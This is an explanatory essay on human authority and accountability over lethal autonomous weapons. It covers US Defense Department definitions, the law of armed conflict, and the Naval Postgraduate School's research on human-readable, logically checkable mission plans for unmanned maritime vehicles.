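# Human authority and responsibility over lethal autonomous robots: mission plans, testing, certification and supervision

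## Weapons that select targets, and the people who answer for them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack a target without further human action. Such weapons predate the public debate about them. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts radar transmitters, could find and destroy them unaided in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, classify missile interceptors and even landmines as autonomous weapons. Newer designs carry software that can recognise objects in a camera image. Russia deployed one, the V2U, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, meaning a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it has a target, then dives into it.

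Much of the appeal of autonomous drones is that they can keep operating when the enemy jams their radio link, whereas a remotely piloted drone becomes of little use. The US government also argues that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less harm to civilians. But about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban, and their concerns include accountability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

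A court cannot try a drone, and an investigating officer cannot make it explain its actions. For a person to order its use and answer for the result, people must specify beforehand what the weapon should do, test whether it does it, and keep some control over it once it is in use. Engineers, lawyers and governments disagree about how much of this is enough and whether it actually leaves anyone accountable.

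The Department of Defense sets out American policy in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, first issued the directive in 2012. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though some news reports have said it does. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In a draft of 3 November, Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 wording as the American definition.

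### Who selects the target

Under that definition, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without "further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and engaging means using force against it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but the attack goes ahead unless the operator does so.

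A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets by itself, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the final approach. The Congressional Research Service uses the common shorthand of a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. It also points out that the classes depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A radar-hunting weapon from the 1990s can therefore count as autonomous even when a drone with far better software does not.

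Even a "fire and forget" missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous, a classification that depends as much on the crew's procedures as on the missile's electronics. Its seeker may home on any suitable object in view, so the crew has to fire it at a time and place where the operator's chosen target is likely to be the only one there.

Whether the operator or the weapon selects the target then depends on what counts as a selection. The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A model of tank does not qualify. If it did, operators would count as selecting the targets of every autonomous weapon, since somebody always tells the weapon what sort of thing to look for. When an officer loads the image of one model of tank, the weapon still selects which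 tank to attack, perhaps an hour later, on a road she has never seen, and that tank may be standing beside a school. An officer who picks out a particular formation has information about those tanks in that place, and can give her reasons for attacking them.

But formations move. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The question is whether the swarm may then hunt them down one by one. The department requires weapons to complete an engagement within limits of time, area and circumstance consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request operator input. A swarm that has to identify which tanks belonged to the formation is arguably selecting targets, and on that reading it should break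 off or request input. But requesting input requires a radio link, and the brigade may have sent a swarm that could operate without one because it had no reliable link.

Other governments have defined autonomous weapons differently. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". By that standard, it could truthfully say it had no such weapons. As recently as March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that no agreed international definition existed, but Lundgren and Wood now report one from a United Nations expert group. It largely follows the American wording but covers only lethal systems, those capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life.

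### One drone, three classes

Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones. Linked through the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate their movements as a swarm. The same drone can be classed as autonomous, operator-supervised or semi-autonomous, depending on the operator's role. An Altius would be an autonomous weapon if it were left to attack with nobody watching. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", who watches and can intervene, which makes it operator-supervised. In the field, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security, an operator has had to make the final decision on each engagement, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

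Outsiders can therefore seldom tell a weapon's class from its hardware. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

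Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that change with the purpose of a deployment. They argue that a missile-armed autonomous drone is still an autonomous weapon on a reconnaissance flight, because its overseers can switch it to strike mode in mid-air. They are right about the machine, and the department partly agrees. It treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous when deciding whether senior officials must approve it, and it forbids commanders to use a weapon in ways inconsistent with that approval. But much still depends on the word "intended", because a drone that could select its own targets can pass as semi-autonomous if its owners undertake never to let it. In the middle of a war, they could drop that undertaking more easily than they could install a missing part.

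They also complain that the American definition is too broad. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that picks out foreign social-media users and posts messages aimed at them. The department avoids most such cases by excluding cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines from the directive. These exclusions don't resolve how to treat software that is separate from the weapon. If a planning system proposes targets and an officer approves them from a list, the missile then fired is officially semi-autonomous, however little the officer knew. CSIS considers treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

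### Four words for answering

Suppose a naval commander sends an unmanned boat against three missile craft lying off a harbour, and it sinks a fishing boat. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean any of four things.

They may be asking about authority, the power to give the order. The White House defines the chain of command as the succession of people through whom "authority, direction, and control" pass. Authority is limited by place, time and means, so an officer may have been authorized to attack those craft but not with that weapon or not in those waters.

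Responsibility, in the narrower sense, is the duty to see that something is done properly, and many more people have it than have authority. A test engineer who passed the boat's camera as fit for use, for example, had a responsibility but never had the authority to fire. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. It makes the armed services responsible for training operators, and for designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, that phrase means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not necessarily manual control of it. Many diplomats and campaigners prefer the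 phrase "meaningful human control", though they still disagree about what it requires.

Accountability is the duty to explain. After the sinking, someone has to tell superiors, investigators and perhaps a legislature what happened and why. They can do so only if the boat and its makers have left usable records, which is why the department insists on technology and data that relevant personnel can audit and explain. The White House writes approvingly of an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", but the passage of the memorandum that holds commanders "responsible and accountable" concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, not the use of weapons.

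Liability means that someone can be punished or made to pay compensation. The department attaches no penalties to the directive, and the White House states that its memorandum gives nobody a right enforceable in court against the United States or its officers. The fishermen's families would have to rely instead on military justice, criminal law, civil claims, or a claim by their own state.

The four often do not occur together. The commander may have had full authority, taken every reasonable care and explained herself frankly, and then there may be nothing to punish. A government may pay compensation even though none of its officers committed a crime. Many critics of autonomous weapons are troubled by a case in which the families are dead, everyone roughly followed the rules, and no person can fairly be blamed.

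### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever weapons they use. A weapon's class does not make an attack lawful or unlawful. Three of the law's rules matter most here, and all three are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its military manual contains versions of all three.

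Under the rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and target only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

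The unmanned boat makes each rule hard to follow in a different way. Distinction depends partly on recognition, such as telling a missile craft from a trawler at dusk, and engineers can measure how often software gets that right. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the advantage of sinking one craft may change within hours. The duty to take precautions lasts until impact, but a commander who loses contact with the boat can no longer cancel the attack herself. The boat can then break off only if its designers and planners have given it conditions for doing so.

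The department's term for the sinking is an "unintended engagement", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This differs from an unlawful attack, because a commander can commit a war crime by hitting exactly what she intended to hit, and an honest mistake after proper precautions may break no rule.

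Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to rewrite its own programming in use would be outright illegal, because nobody could be sure of directing it at a specific military objective or of limiting its effects, as Article 51 of the protocol requires. They add that a state could not establish beforehand that its use would be lawful, which is the purpose of the weapons review under Article 36. This seems too strong for software that adjusts itself only within limits that engineers have already tested. The argument holds reasonably well for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can bound, and it shows how much of the legal case depends on testing.

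### From the plan to the reckoning

The department requires several kinds of test but does not define them in the directive, so this paragraph uses their ordinary engineering meanings. Verification checks whether engineers built a system as specified, and validation checks whether the system does what its users need. For example, a boat passes verification if it always turns away from ships showing a red cross, as specified. The same boat fails validation if the hospital ships where it operates sail unlit and its camera cannot see the cross at night. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. In operational testing, military users run the system under realistic conditions, including an enemy who jams and deceives it. Certification is a formal finding by a competent authority that a system, or its operator, meets a stated standard.

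All this is meant to give "sufficient confidence", which the Department of Defense does not quantify. It wants the risk of unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean a weapon so restricted that it never fires. Tests can inform the decision about what risk is acceptable, but somebody has to make it.

A commander who sends out the boat therefore relies on many people she will never meet. Planners write the vehicle's goals, their order and what it should do when each one ends. Engineers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California have worked on plans that both an officer and a robot can read. Other people check the plan for gaps and contradictions, test the vehicle, certify it, approve it for service and supervise it in use. When it has killed someone, a person must answer for that. Each step depends logically on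 the ones before it, but the steps do not always happen in that order, since a navy may approve a weapon once and write new missions for it every week.

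## Mission plans that a person and a robot can both read

A submarine captain may sail with written orders and then hear little from her superiors for weeks. Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee of the Naval Postgraduate School think commanders could send out unmanned vehicles in much the same way, with a mission plan in place of the captain's orders. Under their proposal, an officer should be able to read the plan, approve it and take responsibility for it, and the vehicle should execute that same plan. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the proposal.

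In the group's scheme, people do the ethical reasoning beforehand and write the results into the plan as limits on what the vehicle may do. Some roboticists would rather build ethical judgment into the machine, which the group thinks is unnecessary and, at the top level of control, dangerous. Davis, Brutzman and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles*, warn that if people let robots reason from general principles, nobody can predict what they will do. They call this the "HAL effect", after the disobedient computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

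### What a commander relies on

Naval commanders have always answered for ships they could not see. The group considers this fair because a commander normally has grounds to trust those ships. The crew has trained and qualified for the task, and has either acknowledged its orders or replied that it cannot carry them out. It can tell how the task is going and whether it is still within the limits the commander set. If she sends a ship without such grounds, she rightly takes the blame for what follows.

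The group asks the same of robots, though a vehicle can understand orders only in the limited sense that its software can match each order to something the vehicle can do and reject any order it cannot match. The engineers derive three requirements from this.

Semantic correctness requires that the officer be able to write a rigorous plan she fully understands, and to satisfy herself that the vehicle will move from one task to the next as she intends in every circumstance she can foresee. Consistent clarity requires that the plan she approved reach the vehicle with its meaning intact. The engineers reject an arrangement in which she understands one version and someone later translates it into vehicle commands. Executable composition limits the plan to tasks that people already trust this particular vehicle to perform, and to constraints for which it can detect an approaching breach.

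Consistent clarity is unusual because a programmer normally translates the officer's orders for the machine. If a robot boat then sinks the wrong vessel, the officer can say the programmer misread her orders, and the programmer can say they were vague. If both had worked from a single text, an investigator could at least see who made the mistake.

The group has not always followed this requirement. *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) proposed that a senior specialist approve the orders and that a series of robot specialists then rewrite them for the vehicle, with one named person accountable at each stage. The group also promotes its command language as easy to convert into those of many robots. Such conversion is compatible with the requirement if the requirement forbids changes of meaning but allows changes of format.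 But then somebody has to show that the converter preserves meaning, and the commander relies on one more piece of software.

### Five goals and eighteen outcomes

In the group's peaceful worked example, an unmanned submarine searches two areas, takes an environmental sample, meets another vehicle and goes to a place where people can recover it. A plain list of these five tasks would cover only the case where every task succeeds. A human captain who cannot get the sample can ask for guidance or use her judgment. The robot may be unable to do either, so the planner has to decide in advance what it should do after each failure.

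| Goal | Task | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2 | Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3 | Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4 | Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5 | Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission abort |

The mission can unfold in 18 ways, which are easiest to count backwards. Goal 5 can end in two ways, success or failure. Goal 4 can also end in two ways, and both lead to Goal 5, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible sequences from Goal 4 onwards. By the same reasoning, there are eight from Goal 3. Success at Goal 2 leads to Goal 3 and failure leads straight to Goal 5, so there are 8 + 2 = 10 sequences from Goal 2. Success at Goal 1 leads to Goal 2 and failure leads to Goal 3, so there are 10 + 8 = 18 from Goal 1. If the submarine always attempted all five goals, there would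 be 2⁵ = 32.

An officer could talk through 18 cases in an afternoon. In 2012 Brutzman, McGhee and Davis talked through the six cases in a simpler version. Afterwards they wondered why their orders sent the submarine home if it failed to get a sample in Area A, when it could try Area B. They also wondered why it carried on after getting a sample, if getting one was the purpose. They asked whether the original wording was a mistake, and concluded that only a higher authority could decide that.

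The branch remains unchanged in the plan that Brutzman and Blais presented in 2020, which still contains no order to sample Area B. This does no harm in an example, and it shows why a readable plan is useful. The order is complete, lawful and executable, so a computer would have no basis for rejecting it, but a person who knows the mission's purpose can see that it may be silly.

### Limits, and what the vehicle does when it nears one

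A submarine could search the whole of Area A and still have put a ferry in danger on the way. The group therefore adds constraints, conditions that must hold while the vehicle pursues a goal or throughout a mission. There are six in the example:

- From launch to recovery, the submarine must keep its navigational accuracy within acceptable limits.
- Its safety equipment must also work throughout.
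- It must be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres, again throughout.
- All mission systems must work during Goals 1 to 3.
- During Goals 1 to 4 it must stay either 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.
- During the same four goals it must keep at least 1,000 metres from any surface vessel it detects.

Each of these constraints makes sense alone, but they can conflict. The submarine may pass under a shipping lane at a depth of 20 metres, but it must also stay 1,000 metres away from any ship it detects, and it is likely to detect ships there. If the second vehicle waits on the surface, the submarine cannot both meet it and stay 1,000 metres away, so the planner must make an exception or have the second vehicle dive. An officer can find such conflicts in the plan if she reads the constraints together.

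*Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) still treated a breach of a constraint as an ordinary failure, and suggested a separate outcome only as a possible improvement. In the group's later version, each goal can end in success, failure or an impending violation, and the planner must say where each outcome leads. The violation is "impending" because the vehicle should stop before it breaks the rule.

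Suppose the submarine is searching Area A when a trawler heads towards it. If its software records a failure, the plan sends it to Area B, as if it had searched Area A properly and found nothing. But it has not finished the search, and the fishing fleet may be working in Area B too. A separate branch for rule violations lets the planner choose another response. In the group's test runs, a violation during Goal 1 sends the submarine to the rendezvous, skipping Area B. Recording violations separately also lets an investigator tell later whether the vehicle was unable to do something or stopped because of a rule.

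*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) sharpens the difference by reserving "failure" for what is final and irrecoverable. An engine that does not start at the first attempt leaves the goal unfinished. But the group's earlier paper, *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), blurs the difference by also using "constraint" for a time-out or for a case in which the vehicle cannot determine whether it succeeded. An officer who finds only "constraint" in the log cannot know whether the submarine met a trawler or ran out of time, so the vehicle would need to record the reason as well.

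The extra outcome makes the plan considerably longer to rehearse. In the test runs, a violation at Goal 4 sends the submarine to Goal 5, and one at Goal 5 aborts the mission. Suppose that the planner also sends it to Goal 5 after a violation at Goal 2 or Goal 3. Counting backwards again:

- From Goal 5 there are 3 sequences.
- From Goal 4 there are 3 × 3 = 9.
- From Goal 3 there are 9 + 9 + 3 = 21.
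- From Goal 2 there are 21 + 3 + 3 = 27.
- From Goal 1 there are 27 + 21 + 9 = 57.

The mission now has 57 possible sequences, up from 18, with no added goals. If violations at Goals 2 and 3 instead send the submarine on to the next goal, there are 93. A plan of ten goals in which each always leads to the next would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is too many for any officer to rehearse.

A reviewer could save time by checking each branch of a plan separately instead of going through every sequence, because the submarine's next goal depends only on the current goal and how it ended. The five-goal plan has 15 branches and the ten-goal plan has 30. This check should catch a branch that leads to the wrong place, but it is less likely to catch a bad combination of branches, such as the one that brings the submarine home without a sample and without having looked at Area B. The group prefers to keep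 the top level of a plan small enough for people to go through every sequence.

### A robot organised like a submarine crew

For this to work, the vehicle has to keep its overall orders separate from the details of steering. The group uses the Rational Behavior Model, a three-level design from 1993 that copies the chain of command on a manned submarine.

The lowest level, execution, does the work of junior crew members. It moves the rudder and diving planes, runs the engine and reads the sensors, all in real time. The tactical level corresponds to the officers of the watch. It combines those actions into behaviours such as following a course, avoiding obstacles or searching an area, and it maintains the vehicle's model of its surroundings. The strategic level corresponds to the commanding officer. It holds the mission plan and selects the next goal.

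When the submarine starts Goal 1, the strategic level orders a search of Area A and waits. The tactical level might plan a pattern of parallel tracks, and the execution level steers along them. If the sonar picks up the trawler, the tactical level compares the trawler's distance with the 1,000-metre limit and reports an impending violation. The strategic level then looks up the matching branch and orders the rendezvous. The only information it receives about the search is the reply "success", "failure" or "constraint", and it does not deal with positions or speeds.

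A person at a keyboard can give those replies as well as a robot or a simulator can, and the group rehearses its plans this way. The program announces a goal, the officer types how it ended, and the program announces the next one. The strategic level works identically in each case, so she is testing the real orders, but she supplies the replies that the vehicle would have to work out for itself.

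The engineers reject artificial intelligence at the strategic level but would accept it for particular behaviours at the tactical level because, they argue, the plan provides for every reply such software can give. The comparison with a crew overstates what the robot can do here. A good watch officer who sees something strange that the orders do not cover will wake the captain and describe it, whereas the tactical level can reply with only one of three words, whatever it has detected.

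### Goal 1 as the vehicle receives it

The group writes its plans in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which Davis developed in his 2006 doctoral dissertation. The language uses XML, a common format that labels each piece of data so that both people and programs can find it. Its strategic vocabulary has twelve kinds of goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous, jam and attack. Simpler orders are modeled on those given on a ship's bridge, such as "come right to course 090".

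Here is Goal 1, without the brackets and closing labels:

| Text in the plan | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Goal description="search operating area A" id="Goal1"` | Describes the goal for a human reader and gives it a label that other parts of the plan can use |
| `Search datumType="area" requiredPD="0.8" singleTarget="false"` | Search an area, with a 0.8 probability of detection, for more than one target |
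| `OperatingArea`, then `Rectangle` | The search area is a rectangle |
| `NorthwestCorner`, then `LatLonPosition latitude="36.69" y="-121.90"` | Its north-west corner lies in Monterey Bay, California |
| `Width value="500.0"` and `Height value="3000.0"` | It measures 500 by 3,000 metres |
| `DepthBlock minimum="25" maximum="75"` | Search at a depth of between 25 and 75 metres |

A naval officer could understand most of this after a short briefing. She would have to learn that the numbers are in metres and that "y" is the longitude. The text specifies what to search and leaves the route to the tactical level. She could also work out that the minimum depth of 25 metres ensures that the vehicle follows the shipping-lane rule during the search, but not on the way to the search area.

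A search can meet an order for a 0.8 probability of detection and still miss one target in five. If the targets were mines, an officer might approve that number without fully realizing how many mines could remain.

The other difficulty is that the officer and the engineer could each find the plan clear but understand "success" differently. When the group worked out Goal 1 in detail, it counted the search as a success if the vehicle found the object and as a failure if it covered the whole area without finding it. But the order above calls for several targets and a level of thoroughness, so a vehicle might reasonably report success once it had covered the rectangle well enough, even if it found nothing. If Area A is empty, the submarine goes on to Area B under the first definition but stays to take a sample under the second.

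Software can check a mission plan's text against the language's rules and catch a missing label or a word where a number belongs, but it will accept a correctly formatted latitude for the wrong bay.

A vehicle following a clearly written plan can still be an autonomous weapon by the Department of Defense's definition. If an officer orders it to search Area A and attack any missile craft it finds there, the vehicle selects the target. In 2013, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues instead classed their submarines as semi-autonomous, because a vehicle that meets a legal or moral restriction either goes home or refers the decision to a commander.

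### What has become of the language

The language seems to have changed little in recent years. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL) References* page has a revision date of January 2013 and lists version 2, with version 1.0 deprecated. The same format can hold both the orders and the data the vehicle recorded, so an investigator can compare them directly.

The group's 2020 report for the arms company Raytheon, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, applied the method to four naval scenarios. In a project flyer, the Naval Postgraduate School described its test missions as entering technology readiness level 5, roughly the middle of a nine-step scale, on the basis of simulation. By 2022 the researchers had written software that translates plans into the programming languages Java, Lisp and Prolog. The school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and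 Robots* page still gives the long-term objective as demonstrating that no technological limitation prevents people from placing the same ethical constraints on robots as on human beings.

Others have also produced common formats. The group planned to evaluate the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, a set of standards the US Navy has been developing for surface and underwater vehicles. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* documents a standard for exchanging mission messages between vehicles, sensors and software on land, at sea, in the air and beyond. A shared message format helps machines work together, but it does not necessarily give an officer a plan she can read from beginning to end.

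The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, is taking a different approach. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* reports that in early 2026 the unit announced a $100 million prize for software that turns an officer's plain words into tasks for several vehicles. Consistent clarity rules out this kind of translation if the officer approves only what she said. The two ideas could be combined if the software drafted a structured plan from her words and she approved the draft before any vehicle received it. She would then have to read the draft carefully, which is work the software was meant to save her.

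### What an officer cannot read off the plan

In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a briefing for a Navy working group, Brutzman and Blais (2020) propose testing any plan by asking whether an officer can say that she understands and approves it for a human-robot team or, equivalently, that her own people could carry it out. If she cannot, the plan probably needs more work. This is a sensible test of clarity, but passing it proves less than Brutzman and Blais suggest.

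People overlook mistakes even in plans that they can read. In 2012 Brutzman, McGhee and Davis ordered their submarine to skip ahead to the rendezvous if it could not search Area A ethically. In their printed log of a test run, somebody answers that an ethical search is impossible, and the submarine proceeds to Area B instead. The researchers counted 19 possible sequences of answers, examined them all and agreed that the program applied the constraints correctly. The orders as written allow only 18, and a detour to Area B accounts for the extra one. The printed program does follow the orders, so the log probably came from another version. In 2013 the group reprinted the order and the log, one directly above the other.

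The people who missed this mistake had written the plan themselves, and it had only five goals. An officer hurriedly reviewing someone else's plan will probably miss more. The mistake is also a good reason to keep the plan clear and consistent across versions, because a careful review does little good if the vehicle then runs a different one.

Sensors are the more serious difficulty. A human crew told to keep 1,000 metres from surface vessels understands that this includes a half-submerged vessel or a raft full of people. A robot can apply the rule only to what its sensors and software can identify as a vessel. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their work assumes the robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. They also left the exact conditions for success, failure and breach out of the formal plan, for people to describe separately in text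 and diagrams. The officer can therefore see in the plan that the robot must avoid vessels, but must look elsewhere to learn what it identifies as a vessel and how often it is wrong.

The constraint that the submarine must be able to detect vessels within 5,000 metres is particularly hard to check, because a broken sonar detects nothing and neither does a working one on an empty sea. Without an independent check on the sonar, a submarine with a broken one will report that it is meeting the constraint. The strategic level cannot detect the error because it receives only the tactical level's reply. In an armed mission, recognition software might misidentify a trawler as a missile craft, and the vehicle might sink it. The tactical level would then report success, and the vehicle would carry out the rest of the plan correctly.

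Davis and colleagues reported in 2016 that they could express and simulate a constraint on navigational accuracy but still needed models of sensor error. Of the twelve kinds of goal, they could fully define and test only patrol, reposition and search. Attack had partial support. Neither the language nor the simulator yet supported the constraints that matter most before anyone fires, which are identifying a contact, establishing hostile intent and keeping a response proportional.

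Part of the group's answer, given on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* page, is that friend, foe and neutral are much easier to tell apart at sea than on land. In 2013 the researchers added that charts show most structures on the seabed, that trawlers and divers are easy to locate, and that there are few other civilians under water. These points are reasonable for a submarine taking samples at 60 metres, but much less reassuring for a boat hunting missile craft off a harbour at dusk, among ferries and fishing boats.

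A planner who distrusts the sensors can also require a person's permission before the vehicle uses force. Brutzman and Blais illustrate this with a scenario involving a friendly hospital ship. In one version, unmanned craft detect electronic signals that resemble an enemy threat, attack automatically and hit the ship. In the other, they must first compare the signals with other evidence and get human authorisation. They do not get it, so they hold their fire, raise the alarm and start looking for whoever sent the false signals.

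That is an advantage of writing constraints into the plan, and it doesn't require an artificial conscience. But the planner must have foreseen the danger, and the craft need a working radio link if they are ever to fire. The officer who receives the request may be a hundred miles away, and much of what she knows about the target will have come from the same sensors the craft use.

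## Checking a mission plan by logic before launch

An officer who rehearses a plan at a keyboard tries one sequence of replies at a time, and she may tire before she reaches one that leads to a bad outcome. Software can try every sequence if the plan has an exact mathematical form. The Naval Postgraduate School group has developed two such forms. The Mission Execution Automaton treats a plan as a simple machine that moves from goal to goal, so a program can run it through every possible mission. The Mission Execution Ontology is a set of logical rules about missions and vehicles that a program uses to check that a plan is logically consistent and that a particular vehicle can carry it out.

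### The plan as a machine

The automaton is a variation on the Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape on which it reads and writes symbols. Brutzman and colleagues replace the tape with an outside agent, which can be a robot or a person, as long as it takes orders and gives one of a fixed set of replies. The group defines the automaton as

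M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q0, F)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the five-goal submarine mission |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The states the machine can be in | Goals 1 to 5, "mission complete" and "mission abort" |
| Γi | The orders it can give to the level below | "Search Area A", "take a sample" and so on |
| Γr | The replies it can receive | Success, failure, constraint |
| b | A blank, meaning that it gives no order | What it issues once the mission is over |
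| δ | A function from the current state and the reply to the next state | Goal 1 and "success" give Goal 2 |
| γ | A function from a state to the order for that state | Goal 1 gives "search Area A" |
| q0 | The starting state | Goal 1 |
| F | The final states | "Mission complete" and "mission abort" |

The machine starts at Goal 1, where γ yields the order "search Area A", and waits for a reply. Suppose the submarine replies "success". Then δ(Goal 1, success) = Goal 2, and the new order is to take a sample. If the reply is now "failure", δ(Goal 2, failure) = Goal 5, and the submarine heads for the recovery position. When it arrives, it replies "success", so δ(Goal 5, success) = mission complete, and γ yields the blank. Without an order there can be no reply, so the machine stops. The group printed exactly this sequence in its log of a simulated autonomous mission.

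All the plan's decisions are in δ, which has 5 × 3 = 15 entries. The planner has to fill in every one, because the definition requires a next state for each combination of unfinished goal and reply. To handle constraints, the plan also needs a set C of constraints and a function τ that lists the ones in force in each state, so that every order includes its limits.

The group also keeps the reusable code separate from the orders. In the programming language Prolog, the reusable code takes 14 lines, five of which handle communication with the person at the keyboard, and the orders for the submarine mission take another 28. Engineers can check the 14 lines once and then check only the orders before each mission.

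The group's automaton generalises the Turing machine, so it can run any mission that a flow diagram can express. But a commander benefits mainly from the restrictions in the version the group recommends for the top level of control, which has no loops and never uses a tape.

### Why the top level may not loop

If a planner changed one entry so that the submarine searched Area A again after a failed search there, it could repeat the search until its battery ran out. The number of possible missions would also be unlimited, so nobody could test them all. Without loops, the submarine attempts each goal at most once. A plan of five goals then ends after at most five attempts and can run in at most 3⁵ = 243 ways. With the branches assumed earlier, it can run in 57 ways.

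The group also forbids dead ends, meaning unfinished goals with no way onward. A submarine that met the second vehicle and had no next order would drift. The group's remaining ban is on unreachable goals, to which no branch leads. Such a goal usually means somebody forgot a branch. If the goal is "ask the commander for permission", an officer may approve the plan because she has seen the request in it, even though the vehicle will never make it. The group lists this ban among the conditions that guarantee a mission will end, but catching forgotten branches is a better reason for it, since an unreachable goal cannot keep a mission going.

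With these bans in place, a program can run every sequence. Jon Cefalu demonstrated one, written in Python, to the group in December 2020. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* page, it tests mission variations exhaustively and detects loops. If such a program finds that every sequence ends in "complete" or "abort", the result is a proof about the plan, whereas testers of most software can check only a sample of possible runs.

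The ban on loops proved hard to keep because ships often repeat tasks. They track a lifeboat until another vessel takes over, or warn a pirate boat, wait and warn it again. The group found that its counter-piracy mission needed loops, with a person at certain checkpoints. Brutzman and colleagues have since relaxed the ban, provided that time-outs ensure the mission ends.

If an officer still aims to test every sequence, a limit on the number of attempts would serve her better than a time-out. Letting the submarine repeat a failed search of Area A once raises the number of sequences from 57 to 93, and each further repeat adds another 36, so two or three repeats are manageable. But a two-hour time-out on a search that can fail within a minute allows 120 attempts and more than 4,300 sequences, which is too many for an officer to run, though software still could.

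### One level down

"Search Area A" is a single state in the plan, but the vehicle needs a whole procedure to carry it out. The group works through a case in which the area contains hazards and nobody has a reliable map. The vehicle treats the area as a grid of cells and explores it by depth-first search, a standard way of getting through a maze. It moves into an untried neighbouring cell and checks for the object. When it has no untried neighbour left, it backs up one cell and marks the cell it left as a "virtual obstacle". It reports success if it finds the object and failure if it runs out of cells.

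This procedure has to loop and keep a record of every cell it has marked. Area A has 150 cells, each 100 metres square. If each cell can be either open or impassable, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible maps, far too many to test them all. The group instead runs tests that together use every branch of the procedure. These tests can show that each branch leads to the right next step, but not that the search works on every map.

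The engineers add that the procedure may need unlimited memory, which makes it a Turing machine, and that in general nobody can prove a Turing machine correct. No single method works for every program, but people often prove particular programs correct, and depth-first search is an easy case. The vehicle moves forward into each cell after the first at most once and backs out of it at most once, so on a grid of 150 cells it must finish within 298 moves. The group accepts that the search of a finite area always ends. Exhaustive testing is no longer possible at this lower level, but proof still is.

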